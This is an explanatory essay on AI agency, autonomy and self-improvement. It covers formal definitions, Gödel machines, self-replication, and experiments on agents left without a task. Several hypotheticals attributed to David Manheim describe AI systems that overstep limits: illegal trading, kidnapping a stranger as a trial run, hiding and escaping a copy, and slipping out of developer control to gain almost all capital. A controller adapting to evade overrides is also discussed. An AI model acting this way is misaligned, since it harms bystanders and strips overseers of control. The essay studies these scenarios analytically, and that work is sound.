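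*A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy* (Luck and d'Inverno, 1995) defines autonomy by where an agent's goals come from. An *object* has attributes and can take part in actions. An *agent* is an object with at least one goal, which may be someone else's. An *autonomous agent* also has at least one motivation, meaning a desire or preference that can lead it to generate goals. An unused coffee cup is only an object, but it becomes an agent when it stores coffee for someone. A waiter who sees a half-full cup has to guess whether someone is still using it, and therefore whether it is an agent.

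Luck and d'Inverno argue that some agents must generate their own goals from motivations. The cup gets its goal from a drinker and a program gets its goal from a programmer, and this chain would never end if every agent got its goals from another. Greed, for example, is a motivation that might produce the goal of robbing a bank. Ordinary programs have goals but no motivations, so they are agents without autonomy. Luck and d'Inverno treat autonomy as something a system either has or lacks. Their "autonomy" is thus closer to having self-chosen goals than to working without people, which is a matter of degree.

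Luck and d'Inverno's hard case is a factory robot with three motivations, which they call achievement, hunger and self-preservation. Normally it sets itself the goal of fitting tyres to cars. When its power runs low it replaces that goal with recharging, and when it is about to overheat it decides to pause. They count this robot as autonomous because nobody imposed these goals on it. But someone defined "achievement" as fitting tyres, and a robot with a flat battery can't fit any, so recharging looks like a step towards a goal that the factory supplied. People didn't choose to feel hungry either, so an outside origin for a motivation cannot be enough to rule out independence. The robot still differs from people in that the factory can rewrite its motivations at any time.

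A stricter standard, which *A Systematic Approach to Autonomous Agents* (Dodig-Crnkovic and Burgin, 2024) takes from research on living things, requires a system to define its own individuality, be the active source of its activity and regulate that activity by norms. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) interprets the last condition to mean that the system itself determines its goals or norms. It also argues that requiring an outside agent to define the boundary between a system and its surroundings leads to an infinite regress, presumably because something must then define that agent's boundary too. A bacterium arguably meets the standard because it maintains its own membrane, but the greenhouse software does not, because the installer decides which sensors and files belong to it.

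*Position* (2025), a paper on whether language-model agents are normal agents, argues that they struggle to satisfy any criterion of agency, including the minimum of being distinguishable from the environment. For example, it is hard to say whether the notes that a scaffold stores are part of the agent or part of what the agent observes. These weaker standards would be little help to a grower deciding whether to leave software in charge for the summer, because a program could fail all of them and still be impossible to stop.

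### A causal definition

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes an experimentally testable definition of an agent as a system that would adapt its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent under this definition, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit would change that price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to it, so the firm counts as an agent.

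Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it reaches the chosen side with probability *p* = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

*P*(cheese | right) = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

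and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. Now suppose an experimenter changes *q* to 0.1 and lets the mouse discover this over repeated trials. The two chances swap, and the mouse switches to the left. The experimenter could also leave the cheese mostly on the right and make the ice so slippery that *p* = 0.25. The mouse should again choose left, because it will probably slide to the right.

The experimenter can then identify the mouse's goal by cutting connections. If its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops adapting to changes in the ice, so its position mattered only as a means of getting the cheese. If its choice no longer affects its position, it stops adapting to the location of the cheese as well. Kenton and colleagues give an algorithm that uses results like these to identify which variables are decisions and which are objectives. They prove that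 the algorithm is correct under assumptions that real systems and experiments will often not meet, including that agents always respond in the best way and that the experimenter can alter every relevant part of the environment.

A thermostat by itself is not an agent, because it doesn't adapt when its actions have a different effect. Suppose it switches on a heater below 20°C, and a technician replaces the heater with a cooler. At 18°C the thermostat switches the cooler on, and the cooler stays on as the room drops to 17°C. If the designers had known about the cooler, however, they would probably have built the thermostat differently. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with its creation process as an agent.

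Recent work also ranks the thermostat low, for other reasons. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) classes it as a delegated system because it compares the temperature with a setting but does not appraise the significance of what it senses. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025), which adapts the causal definition into a set of grades, notes that a thermostat does not have its own model of outcomes, because the model is implicit in the design.

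Kenton and colleagues conclude that the process of training a controller is an agent but that the learned policy, in general, is not. Suppose a developer trains a controller to water a greenhouse by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions and learns to favour those that earn a reward. During training, valve A waters bed A. The developer then freezes the controller and installs it, but a gardener connects the hoses the wrong way round. When bed A is dry, the controller keeps opening valve A, which now waters bed B. If the hoses had been swapped during training, the controller would have learned to open valve B.

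The thermostat and the controller count as agents only if the process that created them is included. Designers adapted the thermostat, whereas a largely automatic program adapted the controller. So including how a system was made does not always mean including much human work.

A language-model agent is harder to classify. Its model is also frozen, yet it might read the flow meter, work out that someone swapped the hoses and open valve B. If an investigator treats each day as a new trial and yesterday's notes as part of what determines today's policy, the agent has adapted. But if the policy is the model's mapping from everything it reads to everything it does, the policy stayed the same and only the input changed. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that such problems are general. Whether a system counts as the source of its action depends on the choice of causal variables, and two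 plausible choices can give opposite answers. It also argues that investigators must choose a boundary for the system, a way to recognise goals and a standard for meaningful adaptation. People who agree on all these choices can still run the test and compare results, but the claim that a system is an agent is incomplete unless the choices are stated.

The causal definition can reveal aims that nobody wrote down. Kenton and colleagues consider a recommender system that chooses content to maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user. If developers built that model from past clicks, a change in how people's opinions respond to content would alter the predictions, and therefore the recommendations. Kenton and colleagues interpret this as goal-directed influence on the user, although earlier researchers had argued that the design gives the system no incentive to manipulate people's opinions.

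An agent in this sense can still be supervised. Kenton and colleagues also analyse a system whose decisions a human can override, and it still counts as an agent. It will generally do worse if it ignores what it knows about the overrides. For example, if the grower cancels every watering longer than ten minutes, a controller that adapts might start requesting nine-minute waterings, even though the grower is still in charge of every pump.

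### Whether following instructions can produce independence

Convincing evidence that a system pursues a goal does not establish whose goal it is. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) defines agency as behaviour driven by an objective that belongs to the system itself. An experimenter can give a language model an objective and show that the objective causes it to deceive. But the model's training and input determine its response, apart from some randomness that does not supply an objective, so the experimenter's objective is enough to explain the deception. The researchers know of no experiment that avoids this problem and uses deceptive behaviour to show agency.

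David Manheim, who writes about risks from AI, uses four imagined systems from 2028 to question whether the distinction matters. In the first, a financial firm trains a model to trade and tells it to use only the funds it was allocated. The model has access to much of the firm's data, and some of the model's best strategies are illegal, such as trading ahead of the firm's own customers. Staff occasionally review the trades but see nothing obviously wrong.

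The second system works for a group that wants to blackmail a government into releasing a prisoner. The group asks for a plan and wants to see it before anything happens. The system settles on kidnapping an official but is unsure this would work, so it arranges a trial run on an arbitrarily chosen person, telling the contractors who carry it out that it is a surprise party. When the system reports that the plan is feasible, the group decides the risk is too high, shuts the system down and erases the logs. Nobody in the group knows that the victim of the trial run is still in a locked room without food or water.

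In the third case, laboratory testers ask a partly trained model to build an autonomous version of itself. The model hides a copy, which later escapes to an outside network. The copy has instructions to be autonomous, so it plans what an autonomous AI would do. Because such systems are illegal in most places, it concludes that it must be malevolent and begins to hide and gather resources.

The developers of the fourth system tell it to be self-aware and choose its own goals. It starts with harmless ones, such as making money and reducing failures in its own components. With the developers' approval, it also builds models to supervise itself. Within months, the developers no longer know how to send it instructions. It eventually controls almost all the world's capital through intermediaries.

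Manheim thinks the trading model is closer to a badly specified goal than to autonomy, and that the abduction was an accident during misuse. The escaped copy is what people usually imagine as full autonomy, but it did what the testers asked, and the fourth system followed its instructions exactly. He concludes that following instructions, combined with carelessness and known kinds of failure, is enough to produce everything people fear from autonomous AI. He argues that if following orders can't count as autonomy, probably nothing can, and the concept is mostly a distraction from the question of whether a given risk is "really" misuse.

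His cases do show that a system can be unsafe even when it started from a human instruction. But the four cases differ mainly in who can still change the system's goal, which is a separate question from where the goal came from. The trading firm could change its model's goal that afternoon if anyone there looked closely enough. The blackmailers could switch their system off, and did, although this didn't help the person in the room. The testers cannot reach the escaped copy, and the fourth system's developers can no longer direct it. A regulator who asked only where the goals came from would group all four cases together, even though a phone call could end the first problem but not the last.

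In the fourth case, it is also harder to say that the system is following an instruction. "Maximise profits" gives a system a specific goal, but "Choose your own goals" is compatible with almost any goal, so it cannot explain why this system chose to make money rather than pursue something else. The rest of the explanation would have to be its training, its circumstances or chance. One could reasonably say that the system chose its goals because someone told it to, just as a student can choose a subject because the university requires one. It is still open whether those goals are the system's own, since they might have come from its training.

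Most present systems have much less freedom than this. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper updated in July 2026, Chai and Railton (2025) observe that people still specify most AI systems' goals, while the systems form sub-goals and plans. A passenger gives a driverless taxi the destination but can't specify every turn and split-second manoeuvre. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess and Go by playing against itself, and its developers argued that it improved as they removed human input. It gained a great deal of independence in how it played, but it could not choose whether to try to win. Chai and Railton add that agency does not inherently require goals to come from outside, since humans and other animals revise their own.

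### From answering questions to acting

Building systems that only answer questions might avoid such problems. A common argument against relying on this is that a system able to answer any question can also answer questions about what to do next, such as "Which way should the steering wheel turn now?" Several times a second, a short program could send the system the view from a car's camera, ask that question and pass the answer to a motor that turns the wheel. The car would then be driving itself, even though the system only answers questions.

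The definitions above support this argument if they are applied to the whole arrangement. On its own, the question-answerer fails Franklin and Graesser's definition in the same way as the payroll program. With the camera and motor attached, each answer changes the next image, and the arrangement runs continuously towards a destination. It can also pass the causal test. If someone reverses the steering, and the questions include this fact, a good question-answerer will answer "left" where it used to answer "right". One that had memorised a response to each image would repeat its old answers and crash.

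So nobody can rule out an agent by examining the model alone. A company might release a model only to answer questions, and a customer could add a loop that acts on the answers. This does not show that the model was already an agent, or that the result will work well. If it is driving a car, for example, the answers might arrive too late, and a model that is right 99 times in 100 could still crash.

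People also remain involved in ways that can be easy to miss in this argument. Someone wrote the loop, chose the question and decided where the car should go. A person could also read each answer before it reached the motor. The question-answering system inside the agent still responds only when asked, but the loop keeps asking it. An investigator therefore has to find out who set up the loop and whether anyone can still interrupt it.

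### Questions to ask of any system

"Is it independent?" is easier to answer as several separate questions:

- Who started it? Someone may have made a request or set a schedule. If neither explains why the system began when it did, it may have shown initiative.
- Who set the goal? The instructions might specify it fully or leave most of it open, and training can supply aims that no instruction mentions.
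- Who chose the means? Manheim's blackmailers asked for a plan, but the system decided to test it on a stranger.
- Who can stop it or change its goal? They also need to notice the problem in time, and switching off the program may not undo what it has already set in motion.
- What does it depend on? It may need electricity, computers, money, accounts and human labour, so a system that nobody supervises could still stop because nobody paid the bill.

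## What such an agent would need, according to theory

Initiative is the easiest of the four capacities to explain. A program can act without a request if it has a schedule, a standing goal or a reward for novelty.

### What can start an action

A schedule is the least demanding option. A timer in the scaffold calls the model at six every morning with the latest sensor readings and an instruction to deal with any problems. If the readings show a failing pump, the model can write to the supplier without the grower asking.

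A standing goal is a condition that an agent should keep true, or a quantity that it should keep as high as possible, for as long as it runs. The agent acts whenever it finds a gap between the world and the goal. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) gives the example of an agent whose permanent goal is to maximise its future reward, which includes avoiding hunger. It is 8:00 in the evening, the fridge is empty and the shops close at 8:30. Nobody has told the agent to go shopping, but the goal and the time are enough to make it leave now and work out the best route later. A standing goal can therefore lead to actions that the designer never listed, as long as the agent can detect the gap.

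A reward for novelty can make an agent act even when nothing is wrong. In *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008), the agent stores everything it observes, and a compressor looks for regularities that let it store the same record in fewer bits. The agent's "curiosity reward" is the number of bits saved. Suppose a week of greenhouse temperatures takes up 8,000 bits. If the compressor discovers that the greenhouse warms up about an hour after sunrise, it can store this rule and its exceptions in 5,000 bits, for a reward of 3,000. If further work on the temperatures saves only another 100 bits, the agent would probably earn more by studying data from the humidity sensor.

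An agent rewarded whenever its predictions fail, as in a version of curiosity that Schmidhuber dates to 1990, could collect rewards indefinitely by watching a screen of random noise. The later rule, which rewards learning progress, avoids this problem because no amount of learning makes noise more compressible. A dark room offers no lasting reward either, since the agent soon predicts it perfectly. The agent is instead rewarded for observations that it cannot yet predict but could learn to. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and colleagues also worked on rewards for learning progress in the 2000s.

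Greenhouse software with this reward might run a pump at an odd hour just to learn how the pipes respond. The designer would still have supplied the reward, so the software would not have chosen its own goal. The experiment could also do damage, such as flooding a bed of tomatoes, even if the software learned a lot from it. Schmidhuber assumes that explaining the past better can only help an agent with its other tasks, and he explicitly sets aside the possibility that curiosity does harm.

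### When information is worth its cost

An agent that already has a goal can decide more precisely what to find out. The value of information is the difference between what the agent can expect if it learns something before choosing and what it can expect if it chooses now:

VOI = E[max *U*(*a*, *s*)] − max E[*U*(*a*, *s*)]

Here *U*(*a*, *s*) is the value of action *a* when the true situation is *s*, E is the average over possible situations, and max means choosing the best action. In the first term the agent learns the situation before choosing an action, while in the second it has to choose one action for all situations.

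Suppose the greenhouse software is considering a new plant feed. If the tomatoes lack potassium, the feed will add £100 to the value of the crop. If they don't, it will do £80 of damage. The software puts the probability of a shortage at 0.6, so using the feed is worth

0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (−80) = £28

on average. Doing nothing is worth £0, so without further information the software should use the feed. A perfect leaf test would let it use the feed only when there is a shortage, which is worth

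0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = £60

The test is therefore worth up to £60 − £28 = £32. All of that value comes from avoiding the 40 percent chance of £80 in damage (0.4 × £80 = £32). In the other 60 percent of cases, the test doesn't change what the software does. Schmidhuber likewise argues that an experiment can be worth doing even if its result turns out to change nothing.

Real tests make mistakes. If the leaf test gives the right answer 80 percent of the time in both situations, acting on its result is worth 0.48 × 100 − 0.08 × 80 = £41.60, so the test is worth £13.60. A test that is right 60 percent of the time is worth nothing, because the feed would still be the better choice even after a negative result. The accuracy has to exceed about 65 percent before the result can change the decision.

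The calculation includes only the costs in the agent's goal. If the grower's private emails would help predict next month's orders, and the goal counts no cost except electricity, the calculation implies that the software should read them. An agent also needs reasonable initial probabilities and values, and the computation grows quickly with the number of possible tests. Ten tests give 1,024 combinations, ignoring order. This is part of the case for a built-in curiosity reward. Schmidhuber argues that an ideal agent with enough computing power would discover for itself when exploring was useful, but that a limited agent, especially one that seldom receives outside rewards, should have that drive from the start.

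### How a machine could build another like itself

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann asked whether a machine could build another machine as complicated as itself. Living things reproduce, and over evolutionary time some have become more elaborate. But a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, which suggests that machines can't do the same. A machine also seems to need a full description of whatever it builds, as well as the equipment to build it, so each generation should be simpler than the last.

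In *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (von Neumann, 1966), published after his death, the machine floats among an unlimited supply of a dozen or so kinds of simple parts, including girders, "muscles" that contract, and devices that join or cut. It has four components:

- The *constructor*, A, reads a description of any machine X and builds X from the surrounding parts.
- The *copier*, B, takes a description and produces two copies of it.
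- The *controller*, C, switches A and B on in the right order, then joins or separates the results.
- The *description*, φ(X), is a chain of girders that works like a punched tape. A side piece at a given position means 1, and its absence means 0.

If the description covers A, B and C themselves, the machine reproduces in three steps. The controller has B make two copies of φ(A + B + C). It then has A build a new A + B + C, which uses up one copy. Finally, it attaches the remaining copy to the new machine and cuts both loose. The offspring can repeat the process, but the parent has used up its own description. Arthur Burks, who edited the book, notes that if B makes three copies, the parent can keep one.

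The machine uses the description twice, once as instructions and once as an object to copy. If A only followed the instructions, the new machine would have no description and couldn't reproduce. The description can't include itself, because it would have to contain a description of the description, and so on without end. Von Neumann's description therefore covers only A, B and C, and the copier adds a copy of it to the new machine without having to interpret it. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, call this double use the key to avoiding the paradox. They also describe how biologists later found a similar arrangement in cells, though cells are more complicated. Ribosomes build proteins by following instructions that come from DNA, while other molecules copy the DNA itself.

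The same method works in software and even in English:

Print the following text twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following text twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction produces a copy of it. The words in quotation marks are the description. They are printed once without the marks, as the new instruction, and once with them, as the new description. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) treats a program that prints its own code as the software equivalent of von Neumann's machine.

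Von Neumann argued that his reasoning was not circular, because he had defined A, B and C to work for any X and only afterwards chose X to be A + B + C. He also showed how the machine could make something besides itself. If the description includes a further device D, the offspring will have D too. A random change to the description of D passes to later generations, but a change to the description of A, B or C usually leaves the offspring unable to reproduce. He concluded that machines below a critical size can only build simpler machines, while machines above it can build equally or more complex ones. He guessed that this size was in the millions of parts, but he had neither a good estimate nor a definition of complexity.

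An agent that relies only on its own offspring has to be able to make every component it is built from. A robotic factory that made all its own parts except computer chips would stop when its chips wore out. But an agent doesn't need a constructor that can build anything. *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine* (Pesavento, 1995) cites results by Christopher Langton showing that a pattern can reproduce itself without one.

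This is why software can copy itself much more easily than a physical machine can. A program that copies its own files has only duplicated a description. As Zhang, Yuan and Zhang point out, it relies on an operating system to carry out the copy command, and it needs a computer that something else built. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, a set of university lecture notes, quotes the biologist Sydney Brenner on the equivalent mistake about genes, confusing a description of a function with the function itself. Greenhouse software that designs a pump and sends the drawings to a workshop has produced the description, φ(pump), and the workshop is the constructor.

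### Self-improvement by proof

Most of von Neumann's random changes would be harmful, so a self-improving system needs a way to tell which changes are worth keeping. The strictest proposal is Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite will be useful.

The machine starts with an ordinary program for its task, such as a watering controller, and runs a proof searcher alongside it. The searcher works from axioms, or starting assumptions, that describe the hardware, the machine's initial code, what is known about the environment, and a utility function. The utility function is a formula for what the machine should maximise, typically its expected total reward over the rest of its lifetime. This formula accounts for time spent computing, including the search for proofs.

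The searcher tries out possible rewrites together with possible proofs about them. It stops when it has proved a statement of this form:

*u*(switch to the new program now) > *u*(keep running the current program)

The machine then switches to the new program, which may replace any part of the software, including the watering controller, the proof searcher or both.

Schmidhuber argues that the machine would not accept a small improvement if a much better one were likely to turn up soon, because "keep running the current program" includes continuing to search. Waiting would then have the higher utility, so the machine couldn't prove that it should switch now. In this sense each switch is the best choice available, but only according to the given utility function and only if the axioms are consistent. If an axiom were wrong about tomatoes, the machine could still find a valid proof for a switch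 that kills the crop.

A Gödel machine can rewrite its utility function, but only if it first proves that doing so is better according to the existing one. A machine built to grow tomatoes would therefore adopt another goal only if it proved that the change would lead to more tomatoes. So complete freedom to modify itself does not give a system self-chosen goals. Self-improvement also need not make the machine more intelligent. Schmidhuber describes an environment in which the best policy is to repeat one rewarding action forever, as fast as possible. In that environment, the machine might delete most of its own software, including the part that searches for proofs.

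### Why proofs are impractical

Some obstacles are matters of principle. Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system capable of ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so a Gödel machine will ignore some changes that would help it. A related result, Rice's theorem, implies that no general procedure can decide every interesting question about what programs do. Schmidhuber replies that these results matter less to a machine that will run for a limited time and encounter a limited number of events, and that people face the same limits. His reply is fair, because a grower needs only a proof about one watering rule, not a method that works for all possible programs.

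For that rule, the practical obstacle is usually the axioms. To prove that watering at dawn is better than at noon, the machine would need formal assumptions about weather, soil, leaking pipes and tomato prices. These can include probabilities, so the machine doesn't have to be certain about the weather, but it still has to start from an accurate set of possibilities. Better theorem provers would speed up the search for a proof, but they wouldn't make the assumptions more accurate.

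An agent built around a language model is even harder to describe with axioms. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) give the example of adding a testing tool to a coding agent. Whether this seemingly obvious improvement helps depends on how the model was trained and what the agent is working on, and a tool designed for one setup may confuse the agent in another. They consider it impossible in practice to prove that most changes are beneficial, so their self-modifying system tests each new version on programming tasks. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), there was no feasible version of Schmidhuber's idea until powerful language-model agents became available.

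Tests can mislead in ways that valid proofs cannot. If an agent tries 100 useless changes and each has a 5 percent chance of looking beneficial by luck, it will accept about five of them. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, propose a compromise in which the system accepts a change only if the evidence is strong enough to keep the risk of error across the whole series of changes within a set limit. For example, if each of the 100 changes had to pass a test with a 0.05 percent error rate, the chance of accepting even one useless change would be at most 5 percent. Under this stricter standard, the system runs more trials and rejects some real improvements. The guarantee covers only what the test measures. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) treats it as a separate question whether a modified agent will still perform well on data it has not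 seen.

### How improvements add up

A system that correctly identifies every improvement may still not improve much, because the outcome depends largely on whether later gains are as big as earlier ones. If performance rises by 50 percent in each of ten rounds, it ends at 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 times the starting level. If the first gain is 50 percent and each later gain is half the one before (25 percent, then 12.5 percent), performance ends at about 2.4 times the starting level. The table also includes a case in between, where each gain is nine-tenths of the last.

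| Rounds completed | Constant gains | Each gain nine-tenths of the last | Each gain half of the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 2.18 | 1.88 |
| 3 | 3.38 | 3.06 | 2.11 |
| 5 | 7.59 | 5.54 | 2.31 |
| 10 | 57.7 | 16.3 | 2.38 |

If the gains halve each round, the total would stay below 2.4 however many rounds there were. But after two rounds the three cases are still fairly close, and noisy tests might not distinguish them. So a few successful rounds of self-improvement are weak evidence about what would happen after ten.

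The length of each round also matters. If the first round takes a month and each later one takes twice as long as the one before, ten rounds take 1,023 months, or about 85 years. A 58-fold increase over 85 years would be much less alarming than the same increase over ten months.

A system that improves its performance by a fixed method will tend to find the easy gains first and then run out, while one that also improves its method may find later gains more easily. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, following Roman Yampolskiy, call these weak and strong recursive self-improvement, and they write that no deployed system has convincingly achieved the strong kind. Improving the method doesn't guarantee constant gains, since the remaining problems may become harder faster than the method gets better.

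They also propose that self-improvement has a threshold like von Neumann's critical size. In their formal model, a program can keep modifying itself without outside help only if it has a usable description of itself and can simulate what the described program would do. They call this ability introspection, in a technical sense that does not involve consciousness. They acknowledge that a program could keep modifying itself while its performance stalls or falls. An agent that human engineers or an outside test can correct can improve without a complete description of itself.

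### What lasting physical independence requires

These theories assume that the machine's physical needs are met. Von Neumann put off the question of fuel and took the parts as given, remarking that he had "thrown half of the problem out the window", possibly the more important half. The Gödel machine's hardware is likewise assumed to run until the end of its life.

In practice, people have met these needs. Alex Flint, an independent AI risk researcher, observes that every powerful system so far has had humans as building blocks. He calls a system powerful if people built it and a small change in it could have a much larger effect on the future of life on the planet. Legal systems, financial systems and governments are examples. A court can't serve a summons without its staff. Google's search engine answers each query without human help, but it would stop working without the people who maintain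 its software, data centres, generators and routers. The Curiosity rover does a few things on Mars without human intervention, but it influences the future only through the people who collect and use its data. Flint argues that AI could lead to the first powerful systems that do not need people in this way.

To last without people, such a system would need:

- **Computing hardware.** A program could rewrite itself to run on fewer or older machines, but it could not run on none, and the machines it had would eventually fail.
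- **Energy.** Schmidhuber imagines a robot that needs a litre of petrol an hour and has to find hidden depots. Good software could plan the route and waste less fuel. It couldn't refill the depots.
- **Materials.** Replacement chips, motors and cables start as ores and chemicals that something has to extract, refine and transport. Software could find substitutes or recycle more, which would reduce this need without removing it.
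- **Repair.** Software can notice that a disk is failing and move the data elsewhere. Replacing the disk is physical work.
- **Hands.** All the needs above eventually involve moving objects, so the system would need either robots or people it had hired or persuaded.

Better software could therefore meet the agent's needs for planning, diagnosis, design, and the control of existing machines, which all consist of information. It could reduce the need for energy and hardware, but it could not produce either by computation alone. Even with a perfect design for a chip factory, someone or something would still have to build the factory.

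How much this matters depends on how long the system has to last. With a spare pump and a charged battery, the greenhouse software might run for a weekend without human help, but to run for twenty years it would need a source of new pumps and batteries. Schmidhuber considers a machine with a 100-year life that spends its first ten years building faster hardware. If it earned no reward during those years, the new hardware would have to raise its rate of reward by more than about 11 percent (100/90) to be worthwhile. An agent might easily prove that the hardware was worth building and still have no means of building it. Freitas and Merkle include the ability to handle energy and materials, as well as information, among von Neumann's conditions for a self-replicating machine.

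Hiring people is a way around most of these limits. A system with money and a bank account could rent computers, pay the electricity bill and book an electrician, much as a company does. This would give it a lot of independence from supervision, but humans would still be part of it, and it would stop if enough of them refused to work. They might not know they had a reason to refuse, since an electrician who repairs one data centre may have no idea which programs run there. Flint also points out that the people inside a system generally can't influence it or shut it down.

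Flint also argues that human building blocks limit how fast a system can improve. Engineers can improve machines by trial and error, but they have not been able to do the same with human minds, so every powerful system so far has had parts they could not improve this way. Human work can limit the speed considerably even if it is a small share of the total. Suppose an improvement cycle takes ten days, one of which a technician spends installing new equipment. If software cut the other nine days to nothing, the cycle would be only ten times as fast, and any further speedup would require shortening the technician's day.

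## Experiments on starting activity, gathering information and working unaided

### What agents do without a task

A direct way to look for initiative is to run an agent without a task. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025) did this with six models: Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, o3, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model had three runs of ten cycles. At the end of each cycle, the agent wrote a note to itself, and the scaffold immediately started the next cycle with that note as input. The agent could save and search memories and message a human operator, who could only reply. It had no other tools, so it could not browse the web, run code or change anything beyond its own memory.

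All 18 agents found something to do. Szeider groups the runs into three patterns:

- *Systematic production* (7 runs). The agent set itself a project and worked through it. All the GPT-5 and o3 runs went this way, as did one Grok run.
- *Methodological self-inquiry* (4 runs). The agent ran small experiments on its own behaviour. Two of these runs used Sonnet, one Gemini and one Grok.
- *Recursive conceptualisation* (7 runs). The agent philosophised about its own nature. This group includes all three Opus runs, two Gemini runs, one Grok run and one Sonnet run.

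One o3 agent spent its first two cycles deciding to build a knowledge base, choosing ant colonies as its topic and outlining how ants find routes. Ants leave trails of scent chemicals called pheromones, and programmers have copied this in algorithms that look for short paths. In cycles 3 to 5, while studying how such algorithms fail, the agent proposed a "negative pheromone" to mark routes to avoid and sketched a program that would use it. In cycles 6 and 7, it analysed a simplified version with two routes and worked out when the algorithm would settle down or oscillate. It then planned a simulation and wrote the code. Since it couldn't run the code, it spent cycle 10 checking it by reasoning alone, found four bugs and planned to fix them. Its prediction that negative pheromones would prevent failures remained untested.

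A Gemini agent in the self-inquiry group predicted that its first action in the next cycle would be to message the operator, but it began by reading its own notes. It recorded the failure and switched to predicting broad kinds of action. This was a sensible response to a failed experiment, but it made the test easier to pass.

The agents differed most in how often they contacted the operator, from an average of 0.7 messages per run for o3 to 8.3 for Sonnet. Szeider suggests that this reflects different degrees of autonomy, but the number is hard to interpret because Sonnet started more interactions, which is one of the four capacities, while o3 managed with less human input. The operator's replies also influenced some runs. When the Gemini agent asked about its purpose, the operator told it to explore freely and generate its own goals.

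No agent asked for more capabilities or tried to keep running after its session ended. Any agent could have sent a request, so the lack of requests is mildly informative. The lack of attempts to keep running is much less informative, because an agent with only a memory and a message tool had almost no way to do so.

### How much the instructions explain

At the start of every cycle, Szeider's agents received a system prompt that described them as designed for continuous exploration and included the instruction "you must proactively choose what to explore". An agent that picked ant colonies chose its own topic, at least in the sense that nobody had named it, but it was following Szeider's instruction to choose one. The scaffold also restarted the agent after every cycle, so it never had to decide whether to begin.

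Presgraves does not count a clock that restarts a system as a rule that explains its activity, provided the clock only supplies computing time and the activity depends on the system's internal state. A program that posts a quotation every hour is following a schedule, but one that starts every hour and acts on the contents of its memory may be directing itself. Discounting the restarts seems reasonable for Szeider's cycles, but not for the request to explore, which supplied a purpose as well as time.

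Some agents that act without a task may only be continuing what they were already doing. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) took situations from the middle of agents' work in simulated households, science exercises and online shops, and replaced the task description with "xxxx". The agents could still see their earlier actions and the current state of the environment. They often kept acting, and some acknowledged that the task was missing before they proceeded. If an agent would continue even with "xxxx" as its task, its activity without a task is weak evidence that it can act independently.

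For *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) built four sets of office files for agents to work with: a city's participatory budget, a hospital's ward planning, a college's course catalogue and a waterway monitoring programme. The files contained problems that a diligent employee might deal with, such as pending reviews and gaps in the records. Nothing changed during a run unless the agent changed it, so no new email or question from a colleague could prompt it to act. Ten models each worked for up to 50 turns under prompts such as "Do what you want." and "You have no assigned task."

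In 80.3 percent of these open-ended runs, the agent wrote no file and continued until it reached the turn or time limit. Agents read the office records in 96.9 percent of runs, but often just reread the same files. Only 18.7 percent of runs produced a file or a task that the agent set itself. The rate was 16 percent in a nearly empty set of folders, so the presence of useful work made little difference.

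These results look very different from Szeider's, even for the same model. Claude Sonnet 4 was active in all three of Szeider's runs, but it produced a file or a self-chosen task in only 32.2 percent of Kozachek and Srivastava's. Much of the difference probably comes from what the researchers counted. Szeider would clearly count an agent that wrote itself ten philosophical notes as active, while Kozachek and Srivastava wanted to know whether it had done any work. Even their measure can overstate what an agent accomplished. Apertus-8B, a small open model, had the highest rate, at 90 percent, but it wrote only generic filler in about half of its open-ended runs.

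Two features of the experiment may make the agents look more passive than they would be elsewhere. In 32.4 percent of the open-ended runs, the agent stated that it needed an instruction, but it had no way to contact anyone. With a message tool, some of those runs might have counted as starting an interaction. Most of the models were also small or, by late 2026, old. When Kozachek and Srivastava added the prompt "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing.", nine of the original models worked on one of the planted problems in 3.1 percent of runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a newer model tested only with this prompt, did so in 87 percent, but it also wrote a file that contradicted the records in 35 percent of its runs.

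A newer model was even more active on a simulated island. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) gave 13 agents running Claude Opus 4.7 a virtual body, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring, and left each there for thirty hours. The scaffold sent each agent the word "Begin" and prompted it to continue whenever it stopped. The agents climbed hills, stacked towers, spelled their name in cubes and bowled with the rock. One drew a different figure on the ground in each of 25 consecutive hours. Another reviewed its record of fifty juggling catches, found that the cube had never really left its hands, cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules.

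Each of these agents had a file describing it as naturally curious, easily bored and fond of exploring. The file was, in effect, a verbal version of Schmidhuber's numerical curiosity reward. To test how much the description mattered, Cloos and colleagues also ran five agents without the file and with a shorter prompt, but the 13 island histories all come from agents that had the file. These histories show that a recent model can turn a general disposition into thirty hours of varied activity, but not that the model would have supplied the disposition itself.

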